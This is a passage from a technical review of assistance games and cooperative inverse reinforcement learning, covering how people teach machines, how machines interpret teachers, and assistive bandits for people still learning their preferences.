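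A literal machine learns little from her waiting, because it assumes that she acts as if it already knew the recipe. In that case, she could leave the spinach to the machine even if she wanted salad. A pedagogic machine assumes that she knows it is unsure of the recipe. If she wanted salad, she would have added spinach to make that clear, so the machine infers from her waiting that she wants soup.

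Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Let the machine give soup a probability of 0.2. If a literal machine thinks that she would wait half the time under either recipe, the probability stays at 0.2. If a pedagogic machine thinks that she would wait with probability 0.9 when she wants soup and 0.1 when she wants salad, it becomes

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69

The simulated person takes the same actions in both of the solutions that Fisac and colleagues compare, but the machine interprets them differently. Only the machine that treats her actions as deliberate teaching finishes the soup. Her waiting is this informative only because she is always paying attention.

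Fisac and colleagues also compared the two approaches on a version with four recipes, all equally likely at first. The table shows how often the pair cooked the right one:

| The person's reliability | Watching (IRL) | Teaching equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

At β = 5, the pair succeeds more than twice as often with teaching as without it. It also succeeds more often than when a literal machine watches a person who makes no mistakes. At β = 1, teaching barely helps. Picking one of the four recipes at random and cooking it correctly would succeed 25% of the time.

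The noisily rational formula shows why β matters so much. Success is worth 1 and failure 0, so a person is at most e^β times as likely to choose an action that guarantees success as one that guarantees failure. That limit is 148 at β = 5 but only 2.7 at β = 1. A person with β = 1 often sends the wrong signal, and because the machine's model of her uses the correct β, it can't give much weight to any of her actions.

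### Solving larger games, and separating the teacher from the learner

The coordinator described earlier has to consider every rule it could give the person. A rule assigns one of her actions to each value of θ, so there are |A_H|^|Θ| rules. The coordinator pairs each rule with each of the machine's actions. If each player has three actions and there are six recipes, there are 3⁶ × 3 = 2,187 pairs to consider at every step.

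Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) avoid this in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A plan for the machine specifies how it will respond to each thing the person might do. Because the person knows θ, the algorithm can calculate her best action for any plan directly. It can ignore every other rule, which leaves only the machine's three actions to consider. Malik and colleagues prove the result is still optimal. The method also works for people who make mistakes, as long as their choices depend on how good each action is for the pair.

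They tested it on cooking games with two ingredients. With three recipes, the standard exact method took 395 seconds and theirs took 0.11 seconds, about 3,500 times faster. With four or more recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while theirs solved a six-recipe game in 0.31 seconds. These are still small problems. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) say in *AssistanceZero* that earlier assistance games had around ten or fewer possible values of θ. They solve far larger games by training the machine to assist a fixed model of a person.

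Malik and colleagues found solutions in which the person takes some actions only to inform the machine. In one game, the person wants either a sandwich, made from meat and two portions of bread, or a soup of meat, bread and two portions of tomatoes. The machine starts with the meat. If she wants soup, she prepares tomatoes, the only ingredient that the sandwich doesn't need. If she wants a sandwich, she waits, because preparing bread would be consistent with either recipe. Waiting makes no progress on the meal, but the machine can infer from it that she wants a sandwich, since in this solution she would have prepared tomatoes if she wanted soup. In games with three ingredients, the pair always cooked the right recipe this way, while IRL failed up to half the time.

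These comparisons change the person and the machine together, so they can't show which of the two is responsible for the improvement. Malik and colleagues therefore tested each kind of simulated person with each kind of machine, using four recipes:

| Person | Pedagogic machine, expects no mistakes | Pedagogic machine, expects mistakes | Literal machine, expects no mistakes | Literal machine, expects mistakes |
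|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches, no mistakes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Teaches, some mistakes | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Doesn't teach, no mistakes | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Doesn't teach, some mistakes | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

Most of the gain comes from the person. A literal machine that expects no mistakes does as well as a pedagogic one when she teaches, but no machine does well when she doesn't. In the soup example, everything depended on the machine's interpretation, so the relative importance of the person's teaching and the machine's interpretation seems to vary with the task. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with a wider range of simulated people, including some with a habit of waiting.

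The last column qualifies the finding that a machine should allow for some noise. In this task, a literal machine that allowed for mistakes was the worst partner for someone who taught, because it gave too little weight to her signals, but the best for someone who made mistakes and didn't teach.

*Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022) also varies the teacher and the learner separately, with software in both roles. A naive teacher's demonstrations identified the goal correctly 82% of the time, while a pedagogical teacher's always identified it. Any learner learned faster from the pedagogical teacher, and a learner that expected to be taught did better still. That learner and the pedagogical teacher reached perfect performance twice as fast as a literal learner with a naive teacher.

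### Agreeing on what a signal means

The people in all these results are simulated, and in the equilibrium solutions the person and the machine also interpret each action the same way. Fisac and colleagues point out that there may be more than one such interpretation. Suppose a person can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Matching the colors is the obvious convention, but swapping them works equally well if the person and the machine both use it. If they follow different conventions, the machine will bring the wrong object every time.

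Fisac and colleagues expect people to settle on whichever convention stands out, as people often do with each other. The block-building method similarly starts from what a person would do if she were working alone. Neither approach guarantees that a particular user will choose the same convention as her machine. She also has to keep track of what the machine believes. Fisac and colleagues assume she can infer this from its behaviour, and they treat her errors as part of the noise in her choices.

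Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be feasible to have both players follow a policy computed for them. They consider it an important problem for later work to find out how two independent players could reach an equilibrium.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) addresses that problem for a person and a machine that interact repeatedly. In each round, the person sees what she currently wants and acts, the machine sees her action and responds, and then both see the reward. She follows a plan for both players and rarely revises it, so that the machine has time to learn what her actions mean. The machine uses a learning method that adapts quickly when she does revise it.

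Over many rounds, the pair's average reward is guaranteed to approach at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most experts doubt. The 63% figure is for the worst case, and players may do much better in an ordinary game.

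The pair still benefits from agreeing beforehand on a code that lets her announce a new plan through a sequence of actions. Halving the average shortfall from this guarantee takes about four times as many rounds with the code and about 16 times as many without it.

These results replace the assumption of a shared equilibrium with other strong assumptions. The machine must see the true reward after every round, which is usually impossible when it is uncertain what the person wants, and the person must follow a prescribed algorithm. In a very preliminary pilot with 12 people, Malik and colleagues began to examine whether real people teach in anything like the way these models predict. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) examines the same question using data from human teachers.

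## How people teach in practice, and how a machine should interpret them

People act in ways that are easier to learn from when they know that someone will learn from them. But they vary in how much they do this, and they don't closely match the models of ideal teaching in the previous section. A machine that assumes people are teaching can therefore do worse than one that assumes they are only trying to do the task.

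### Showing and doing

*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) compared people who did a task with people who did it to show someone else how. In the first experiment, 59 people moved through a grid to one of three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goals, while the others earned one based on how well a partner did after seeing their moves.

People with a partner tended to take routes that ruled out the other goals, even though reaching a goal is enough to reveal it. For two of the goals, they did so in an average of 1.82 out of three trials, compared with 1.05 for people without a partner.

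The researchers had predicted this with a model in which a person who is showing a task chooses her path by what it would teach:

P(path | θ) ∝ P(θ | path)ᵏ

Here P(θ | path) is the probability that a literal observer would assign to θ after watching the path, and k sets how strongly she favours instructive paths. Ho and colleagues illustrate this with the example of teaching even numbers. Both {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} are correct examples, but a learner who saw only the first would probably think the concept was "the number 2".

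The model predicted no difference on the way to the third goal, but people with a partner swerved more often there, perhaps to make their final approach look deliberate.

In the second experiment, 58 people crossed a grid to a goal worth 10 points. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or cost 2 points, which gives eight possible rewards, and everyone played a round with each. All of them knew which colours were safe. Half also knew that another person would watch them, apply the lesson to a different grid, and add the points to their bonus. The averages for the two groups were:

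| | Doing | Showing |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of visits to coloured tiles, after the first | 82% | 87% |
| Returns to an earlier position | 0.10 | 1.38 |

Both groups earned about the same number of points, because a detour over safe tiles lost none. The experiment shows that people teach when they lose almost no points by doing so, but it doesn't measure how many they would give up to teach. A standard IRL algorithm, which assumes that people are only doing the task, recovered the rewards more accurately from the people who were showing.

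Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, then played the 464 recorded demonstrations to new people, who judged which colours were safe. They told some of these observers that the demonstrator was trying to show them the colours. The odds of a correct judgement were 1.5 times as high when the demonstrator really had been trying to show the colours, and 1.14 times as high when observers had been told this. For someone who would otherwise be right 70% of the time, the first effect would raise accuracy to about 78% and the second to about 73%.

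As in Malik and colleagues' cooking games, what the demonstrator did mattered more than how the observer interpreted it. But observers' confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose about as much when they were told to expect showing (3.6 points) as when the demonstrator was really showing (3.3 points). Expecting to be taught made people more confident but not much more accurate.

The people demonstrating the task believed another person would learn from them. They might teach a machine differently, since most people know far less about how machines learn.

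### When the machine misjudges the person

The equilibrium in the previous section assumes that the machine has the right model of how the person teaches. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan ask what happens when it doesn't. They consider four players:

- H₀, the literal person, simply does the task.
- R₀, the literal machine, responds in the best possible way to H₀.
- H₁, the pedagogic person, adapts to R₀ and does at least as well with it as H₀ would.
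- R₁, the pedagogic machine, responds in the best possible way to H₁.

Let U(H, R) be the payoff that the person and the machine share. In any game with a shared payoff, the four pairings rank as follows:

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The proof takes one line for each inequality:

1. U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because R₁ is the best response to H₁.
2. U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because H₁ does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does.
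3. U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because R₀ is the best response to H₀.

The ranking holds even if the person makes all kinds of mistakes, as long as her attempt to teach the literal machine doesn't leave the pair worse off than if she had just done the task. The payoff can be either reward or accuracy of inference. The ranking implies that mistaking a literal person for a teacher is at least as bad as mistaking a teacher for a literal person.

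Milli and Dragan give the example of a robot that has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is fine. Suppose the robot starts with even odds that grass is allowed and sees someone take the pavement. A literal robot lowers that probability to one third, and a pedagogic robot lowers it to zero.

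Some invented payoffs show what this means for the robot's own choices. Suppose it can later take a shortcut across the grass, which is worth 4 if grass is allowed and −1 if it isn't, or stay on the pavement for 0. At a probability of one third, the shortcut is worth 4/3 − 2/3, or about 0.67, so the literal robot takes it whatever the person did. The pedagogic robot takes it only if she walked on the grass. The average payoffs are:

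| | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic person | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Literal person | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The literal robot has the better worst case, and the theorem guarantees that its worst case is never lower than the pedagogic robot's. But the theorem doesn't establish which robot is better on average. In this example, the pedagogic robot does better on average whenever more than half of its users are teachers. The choice between them therefore depends on how many people teach and how closely they follow the robot's model of teaching.

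### The test with human demonstrations

To find out, Milli and Dragan used the coloured-tile demonstrations from Ho and colleagues' second experiment, which had recruited 60 people. Each machine started by treating the eight rewards as equally likely, updated its belief after every move, and finally guessed the most probable reward. The pedagogic machine assumed that at each step a person values

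reward + κ × (increase in a literal observer's belief in the true θ)

where κ is how much she cares about teaching. The researchers used the settings that Ho and colleagues had found to give the best match to the human demonstrations.

When simulated people who followed these models were teaching, the pedagogic machine was more accurate than the literal one. With real people who were trying to teach, it was slightly less accurate, although the difference was not significant. As predicted, misjudging people reduced accuracy. A pedagogic machine with people who were just doing the task was significantly less accurate than a literal machine with people who were teaching. In this test, the literal machine was the better choice for both groups.

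One cause is that some people who are asked to teach don't. The literal model better described 89.7% of the people who were just doing the task, but the teaching model better described only 70.0% of those who were supposed to be teaching. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70% followed the teaching model and the rest were literal, the pedagogic machine's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal machine's accuracy hardly changed.

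In another simulation, simulated people switched between the two models from one move to the next. When they all used the teaching model for half of their moves, which was the best single estimate for the whole group, the pedagogic machine was still 97% accurate. Accuracy fell to 90% when each simulated person's share of teaching moves matched the estimate for a real person, so variation between people reduced accuracy more than teaching only half the time did.

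This variation can't be the whole explanation, because at 90% the pedagogic machine would still have beaten the literal one, and with real people it didn't. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also depart from the teaching model in ways nobody has yet identified, and that the literal machine is less sensitive to these departures.

### Why a better prediction can give a worse inference

Giving the pedagogic machine a more accurate model of people did not make it better at inferring the reward. The more accurate model was a mixture of literal and pedagogic moves. It predicted the teachers' behaviour far better than either model alone, even when 99% of the mixture came from one of them.

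Milli and Dragan prove that this can happen, using a small numerical example. In terms of the lane-choosing car, suppose there are records of nine drives. Drivers who prefer comfort took the slow lane twice and the middle lane once. Drivers who prefer speed took the middle lane twice and the fast lane four times. Two models give these probabilities for each choice:

| | Slow lane | Middle lane | Fast lane |
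|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort (both models) | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Speed (model A) | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Speed (model B) | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model A matches the recorded frequencies exactly and makes the nine choices four times as probable as model B does. But a car using either model to infer preferences would draw the same conclusion from the slow and fast lanes, and only the middle lane leaves any doubt.

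If the car starts with even odds, model A tells it nothing about a driver in the middle lane, so it gives the right answer a probability of 1/2 each time. Over the three middle-lane drives, that comes to (1/2)³ = 0.125. Model B gives a probability of 2/3 to speed, which is right for two of the three drives, and the product is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 0.148. The worse predictor is the better basis for inference. (The paper misprints an exponent in the second calculation, but its data give this value.)

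The example depends on a second error. The car assumes both preferences are equally likely, but people who prefer speed made two-thirds of the drives. With the correct prior, model A would score 0.148 and model B only 0.128. The wrong prior can't explain the result with human teachers, because each of them demonstrated all eight rewards, so the machine was correct to treat the rewards as equally likely.

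A more general reason is that a prediction score reflects everything about a person's behaviour, while inference depends only on how her behaviour changes with θ. If a model predicts well because it captures habits she has under every θ, those habits won't help the machine tell one θ from another.

Milli and Dragan tested how accurate the machines' inferences were but did not have the machines act on them, so the study doesn't measure how much reward a wrong interpretation would lose.

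### Learning how each person teaches

If people teach in different ways, a machine can try to learn each person's way along with her preferences. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction*, do this by applying Bayes' rule to both unknowns together:

P(θ, s | a) ∝ P(a | θ, s) × P(θ, s)

where a is her action and s is her teaching style. In their example, a person points at one screw that she considers short, and the robot sorts the others into short and long. She might choose a short screw at random, or she might choose the longest of the short ones in order to show where the boundary is.

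A simplified version shows how the robot can tell which she is doing. Suppose there are ten screws, 1 to 10 cm long, and each is equally likely to be the longest that she counts as short. The robot starts by treating the two styles as equally likely, and she points at the 4 cm screw. The probability that she is marking the boundary is then 48%, so one choice is almost no evidence of her style. If she points at the same screw in the next round, the probability rises to 84%, and after a third time it is 97%. By then the robot assigns a 98% probability to the boundary being at 4 cm. If it had assumed she was pointing at random, it would assign only 44%.

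Losey and O'Malley simulated 100,000 people doing a version of this task with some noise. The robot that learned each person's style soon made fewer sorting errors than robots with a fixed assumption. Even when 90% of people pointed near the boundary but the robot began by assuming even odds, its performance converged to that of a robot given each person's style.

Losey and O'Malley then tested the method on a harder problem, with 900 simulated people who demonstrated what to do at every position in a grid. Some people's demonstrations were biased towards nearby positions with high rewards, and others' towards positions with low rewards. The robot that inferred this bias lost less reward than robots that assumed either extreme, even when people made some of their moves at random. However, they did not include a robot that assumed no bias, which is the standard assumption in IRL, so the result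 doesn't show that inferring a person's style is better than taking their demonstrations literally.

The simulated people also mostly used styles already on the robot's list, while the tile experiment suggests that real teachers often don't. Milli and Dragan report that the pedagogic machine was equally accurate with people whether or not it allowed for how pedagogic they were. Learning a person's style is a reasonable response to variation, but it still requires a correct list of styles.

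Cues other than the choice of example might help a machine tell when a person is teaching. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, point out that someone demonstrating how to tie a shoe moves slowly, exaggerates, and pauses at or repeats the important steps. They also describe an observer who is unsure whether an action is meant to communicate anything, and a demonstrator who signals that it is. A machine that could recognise such signals wouldn't have to assume a person is always teaching or never teaching.

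### What teachers think the machine has learned

Milli and Dragan instead suggest keeping the machine simple and helping people teach it. An ideal teacher knows what the machine has inferred at every step, but a real one has to guess from what she sees and can easily be wrong.

*Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviewed 20 studies and compared when each robot updated its knowledge with when a teacher would have thought it did. Some of the robots learned nothing during the session, but scripted movements and glances made them appear to be learning. Their teachers exaggerated actions and adjusted their timing, which took effort and had no effect on what the robots did later.

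Other robots learned only after the session. Teachers who couldn't see what such a robot had learned tended to give it redundant examples. Dallas and colleagues also say that showing people more of the learning process helps them understand it but often requires more work from them, such as answering questions or labelling data. They took their 20 studies from the reference list of one earlier paper rather than doing a systematic review, so these patterns are suggestive.

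Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, tested a simple way to show people what a machine has learned. Participants taught a machine to sort objects into three bins. Each time a participant picked up an object, the machine predicted from its current belief about θ which bin she would choose, and indicated that bin before she moved the object. A wrong prediction showed her what the machine still had to learn, so she didn't have to stop and test it.

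In an online study, 87 people each taught a simulated learner twice, first without this feedback and then with it. Objects in an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and objects in an outer ring belonged in the bin of the same shape. The effect of the feedback depended on the learner:

| The learner's starting point | Sorting accuracy with feedback | Teachers' estimates of what it had learned |
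|---|---|---|
| No initial preference | No difference | Better for both rules |
| Strong initial belief in the nearest bin | Higher | No significant change |
| Unable to represent shape | Lower | Better for the shape rule |

Feedback improved the outcome when the learner had a misconception that teaching could correct. When people saw that the learner was sorting everything by distance, they gave it more examples from the outer ring. They also gave more examples to the learner that had no feature for shape, and kept trying longer before they realised that it couldn't learn the rule. The extra examples probably made that learner worse at sorting, because it had to explain them with the features it had. The robot arm made a similar error when it mistook a twist of the wrist for a preference about height.

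The feedback always came second, so practice may have contributed to the improvement, although everyone had completed a practice task and a quiz beforehand. Having the machine move faster when it was more confident in its prediction made no significant difference to how well people taught.

Huang and colleagues repeated the test in person with 17 students and a real robot, which turned its head towards the bin it expected. They didn't explain what the gaze meant. Nine students worked it out, and the robot learned better from them with the gaze than without it. The rest thought the robot was nodding or looking at where the object had come from, and it learned no better from them with the gaze. Huang and colleagues treat these results as trends because the sample was so small, but telling people what a signal means is an obvious precaution.

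### When a machine has several teachers

A teacher's understanding of what the machine knows can also go out of date. Mirenzi and Admoni (2027), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, use the example of a household robot learning to set the table. One family member teaches it where the cutlery goes on Monday, and another corrects where it puts the mug on Thursday. When the first family member returns, she doesn't know about the correction and teaches the robot about the mug again.

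They use bits to measure how much of other people's teaching she has missed. A lesson that rules out half of the remaining values of θ is worth one bit, and one that rules out three-quarters is worth two. If she has missed D bits, a lesson she expects to be worth b bits may be worth as little as b − D.

To bring her up to date, the robot gives an *understanding statement* before she starts. It shows her two table settings and marks the one it believes is better. The simple version summarises the robot's average belief. In the other version, ToM-2 (second-order theory of mind), the robot tracks what she probably thinks it knows. It then chooses the statement that most corrects her idea of what it knows, among those consistent with its own belief.

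In simulations with four teachers who took turns, the number of lessons the robot needed to estimate θ well grew in proportion to the number of features. For 20 features, the reported rates imply about 22 lessons without statements and 19 with ToM-2 statements. Teachers who always knew what the robot had learned would have needed about 16, while a robot that chose its own questions would have needed about 32. The simple statements did not help with 20 or more features.

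Mirenzi and Admoni also had 101 people teach a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. They took turns with a simulated teacher whose lessons they couldn't see. Each person gave eight lessons with each kind of statement and eight with none. The table shows the advantage of ToM-2 statements, as a multiple of the standard deviation of the differences within each person:

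| ToM-2 compared with | Accuracy of the final estimate of θ | Regret removed by the person's own lessons |
|---|---|---|
| No statements | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Simple statements | 0.24 | 0.07 (not significant) |

All of these effects are small. ToM-2 statements improved both inference and the expected outcome compared with no statements, but clearly improved only inference compared with simple statements. The two columns also measure different things, because the final estimate includes what the robot learned from the simulated teacher, while the regret figure reflects only the person's lessons.

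### Guidance on which examples to give

Even someone who knows what the machine has learned still has to choose a good next example. Mirenzi and Admoni cite Cakmak and Lopes's *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (2012) for the finding that demonstrations selected by an algorithm identify a reward much faster than those people naturally choose. But the algorithm needs the reward as an input, so a machine that is still learning what someone wants can't use it to tell her what to show next.

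A machine can, however, identify which situations are difficult for it. *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (Hou, Hindriks and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that requests demonstrations in order of increasing difficulty. If the task is to push a cube around an obstacle to a goal, the robot first requests demonstrations that start with the cube near the goal, and later ones that start further away. The requests are also meant to teach the person how to choose good examples herself.

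They tested this with 26 people, who controlled a simulated robot arm by joystick. Each person first chose ten examples without help, then gave ten that the robot asked for, and then chose ten more. Finally, she chose ten examples for a new task with a second obstacle. For half of the participants, the robot made its requests in order of difficulty. For the others, it asked about situations where it was most uncertain. The medians were:

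| | Easy to hard | Most uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts while following the robot's requests | 5 | 11 |
| Robot's success rate, from examples chosen after guidance | 90% | 0% |
| Change from examples chosen before guidance | +15 points | 0 |
| Robot's success rate on the new task | 45% | 0% |

People took only about 40% as long to follow the easy-to-hard requests, with no significant difference in workload. Seven of the 13 people who received these requests said they later chose examples of increasing difficulty themselves. In the other group, five of 13 changed their strategy, often without understanding why the robot had needed help in the situations it chose.

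The difference between 90% and 0% exaggerates the effect on teaching, because each group's examples trained a different learning algorithm. In a separate simulation of the same task with an expert's demonstrations, the easy-to-hard algorithm succeeded 100% of the time and the other about 40%. Starting close to the goal probably accounts for some of the reduction in time and failed attempts, because it makes a demonstration shorter and easier.

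The improvement of 15 points is better evidence that people had learned to teach, because the same algorithm was given their examples from before and after guidance. Practice with the joystick could also have contributed. The other group also practised and did not improve, but its algorithm learned so little from most people's examples that better teaching might not have shown. Researchers would have to train one algorithm on both groups' examples to separate the effect on the teachers from the effect of the algorithm.

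## People who are still finding out what they want, and preferences that change

A person can teach a machine only what she already knows about her own preferences. Most of the assistance games described so far assume she knows θ from the start and that θ never changes. But someone arranging a new desk may have to try several layouts before she knows which one suits her, and a passenger may tire of a scenic road after ten trips.

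Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, tested whether preferences stay fixed for even half an hour. People read 50 comics from five series and rated each comic from 1 to 9. Forty saw the series in rotation, while 38 saw them in blocks of ten, one series at a time. Both groups read the same comics, so fixed preferences should have given similar average ratings. For three of the five series, ratings were significantly higher in the rotation group, by up to 0.57 points. Daily comic readers preferred the blocks and everyone else preferred the rotation, although these subgroups had only 16 to 23 people each.

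The readers may have grown bored, or they may have been finding out what they liked. Theorists have studied these possibilities separately.

### Helping someone who is still learning

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, model a person who learns what she likes by trying things. A multi-armed bandit is a repeated choice between options whose average rewards are fixed but unknown, like a row of slot machines. In the assistive version, each round has three steps:

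1. The person suggests an option, based on the results so far.
2. The machine sees her suggestion and picks an option, which may be a different one.
3. She sees what it picked and experiences the reward. The machine never sees the reward.

The pair tries to minimise the total regret

Σ (μ* − μ(aₜ))

where μ* is the average reward of the best option and μ(aₜ) that of the option the machine picked in round t.

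Helping a person is easy if she already knows what she wants and just makes random mistakes, because the machine can pick whatever she has suggested most often. If there are two options and she suggests the better one 80% of the time, a bound proved by Chan and colleagues implies that the machine will make at most five wrong choices on average, however long they continue. Someone who is still learning can't match this, because in a standard bandit regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds, whatever the strategy.

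The same machine can fail a person who is learning. Suppose a passenger knows that a familiar road is pleasant on 50% of trips. A new road is pleasant on 80%, but she doesn't know this. She always suggests the road with the better average so far. There is a 20% chance that her first trip on the new road is unpleasant, in which case she goes back to suggesting the familiar one. A car that follows her suggestions will then never take the new road again, and on average 50% of her later trips will be pleasant instead of 80%. Chan and colleagues prove that a machine that picks her most frequent suggestion can get stuck in the same way.

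To prevent this, the machine must sometimes override her. Chan and colleagues consider a person whose most frequent suggestion is the option with the best average reward so far. They prove that the machine can make the average regret per round approach zero if it never stops trying every option, though less and less often, and otherwise picks her most frequent suggestion. These trials give her the experience she needs to judge each option. In the earlier sections, an active machine gained coverage for itself, but here it gives the person coverage and benefits from her better suggestions.

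### Why a worse learner can be easier to help

Suppose now that every option pays either 0 or 1, and that she follows a simple rule called win-stay, lose-shift. If the last option paid 1, she suggests it again. If it paid 0, she suggests one of the others at random. With three roads, a few trips might go like this:

| Trip | She suggests | The car takes | Reward | Her next suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
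| 1 | A | A | 1 | A |
| 2 | A | B | 0 | C |
| 3 | C | A | 0 | B |
| 4 | B | B | 1 | B |

The car compares the road it took with her next suggestion. The trip was good if they match and bad if they differ. This works even when the car ignored her previous suggestion. It therefore learns every reward one step late and can follow the best strategy known for an ordinary bandit, with the same regret as if it had observed the rewards directly.

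If she followed this rule on her own with the two roads from the earlier example, she would leave the better road after 20% of her trips on it and the worse one after 50%. She would spend two-sevenths of her trips on the worse road and lose about 0.09 per trip indefinitely. With the car's help, her average loss falls towards zero. Her suggestions needn't be sensible choices. The car would learn just as much if she suggested road A after every good trip and road B after every bad one.

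Chan and colleagues also prove a general limit. If the best of N options is equally likely to be any of them, and the machine is to pick a wrong one with probability at most f, her suggestions must carry at least

(1 − f) log₂ N − 1

bits of information about which is best. With 16 options and a 5% error rate, that is 2.8 bits.

A person who settles early on one option may never supply this much information. She suggests her favourite after good and bad results alike, so her suggestions stop revealing anything new. A better observer can't make up for this. In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) prove a limit on what an observer can infer from a learner's choices alone. If the learner tries an option n times on average, no method can guarantee an expected error below 1/(16√n) in estimating that option's value, where values lie between 0 and 1. An efficient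 learner soon stops trying poor options, so she reveals little about how poor they are.

Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, try to recover what the learner currently believes about the options, rather than the options' true values, and run into a similar problem. Under one of their models, if she is equally unsure about two options and picks her favourite 70% of the time, an observer who misjudges that rate by half a percentage point gets the difference she perceives between them wrong by about 0.03 times her uncertainty about either option. If she picks it 99% of the time, the same misjudgement gives an error of 0.5 times that uncertainty. Petriconi and colleagues therefore draw conclusions only from rounds in which she still has a reasonable chance of choosing either option.

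Exploring more doesn't always help, though. Guo and colleagues describe a learner who tries options at random for a set period and then sticks with the best. Her choices show which option did best but not by how much, because what she picked during the trial period didn't depend on the results. Win-stay, lose-shift is so informative because every suggestion depends on the last result.

### Simulated learners

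Chan and colleagues tested these ideas by training a neural network to help several kinds of simulated learner. Each game had four options and 50 rounds, and each option gave a reward of 1 with a fixed probability drawn at random.

With help, the win-stay, lose-shift learner had a regret of 3.5. Help raised her reward by 3.75, so her regret without it must have been about 7.3. The best unassisted learner, who followed a near-optimal strategy called the Gittins index, had a regret of 3.2, which help raised to about 3.9. The learner who was worse alone therefore had the lower regret with help. But this reversal reflects imperfect training, since a machine that copied the better learner would have kept that learner's regret at 3.2. A comparison across many strategies gives stronger evidence. The more a learner's first five choices revealed about the best option, the lower her regret with help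 (a correlation of −0.82).

The machine also needed a reasonable model of how she learns. The table shows how much its help changed her total reward:

| The learner's strategy | Machine knows her strategy | Machine assumes she usually picks the best so far | Machine assumes she already knows what she wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best so far | +2.13 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | +0.94 | −1.97 |
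| Picks each option as often as it seems likely to be best | +0.60 | +0.33 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might turn out well, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.76 | +1.28 |
| Near-optimal | −0.71 | −1.09 | −1.50 |

A machine built on the assumption that the learner already knew what she wanted was worse than no help for four of the five learners. The exception was the noisy learner in the fourth row, whose strategy comes from research on how people behave in bandit tasks, so this mistaken assumption might do less harm with real people. In the middle column, a machine trained for one simple kind of learner helped all four learners who had room to improve, so designers may not need an exact model of how each person learns.

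Chan and colleagues also tried having the person and the machine take turns choosing, and having the machine decide each round whether to act or let her act. In both cases, help still reduced regret for three of the four suboptimal learners, but win-stay, lose-shift became less appealing. She can signal with a poor suggestion without losing reward if the machine can replace it, but not if her choice takes effect.

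When the machine could choose whether it or the person acted, it developed a three-stage routine. It tried the options so that she could learn what they were like, let her choose for a while to see what she had learned, and then picked her apparent favourite for the remaining rounds. A machine that assumed she already knew what she wanted skipped the first stage.

These learners are simple programs, and the value of an option never depends on the situation. Lawrence Chan, the paper's first author, later thought its main contribution was the proof that ignoring a person's learning can leave the pair stuck. Chan also thought the setting might be too simple to be interesting, and found it fairly obvious that informative choices can beat good ones. Training a neural network also avoids the question of how to build a model of human learning into a practical system, and Chan would have preferred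 a simple application with real human data.

Liu and colleagues offer a little evidence about how people feel when a machine chooses for them, although their algorithms saw every rating. The 74 people who chose their own comic series enjoyed the comics about as much in total (319 points) as people who had one of four bandit algorithms choose for them (308 to 324). But 72% of those who chose for themselves said they preferred doing so, compared with 50–68% of the others.

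### When preferences change every round

In the repeated game that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study, the person always knows what she currently wants, but her preferences may change from round to round. The machine in this game observes the rewards, unlike Chan and colleagues' machine.

They measure success by *assistance regret*:

α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward the pair earned)

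Her policy assigns an action to each preference, and the machine's policy assigns a response to each action. The benchmark is the most that any fixed pair of policies would have earned over the whole sequence of preferences. The pair stays fixed even if her preferences change every round. She and the machine aim to earn a share α of this benchmark. In the guarantee described earlier, α is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

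A simple case shows where this number comes from. Suppose her action is only a signal, and she has k signals to choose from. Each response by the machine satisfies some of her possible preferences, so the pair needs k responses that together satisfy as many as possible. They could add one response at a time, always choosing the one that satisfies the most preferences not yet satisfied. Each addition closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best possible set. After k additions, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the optimum, which is never more than 1/e, or about 37%.

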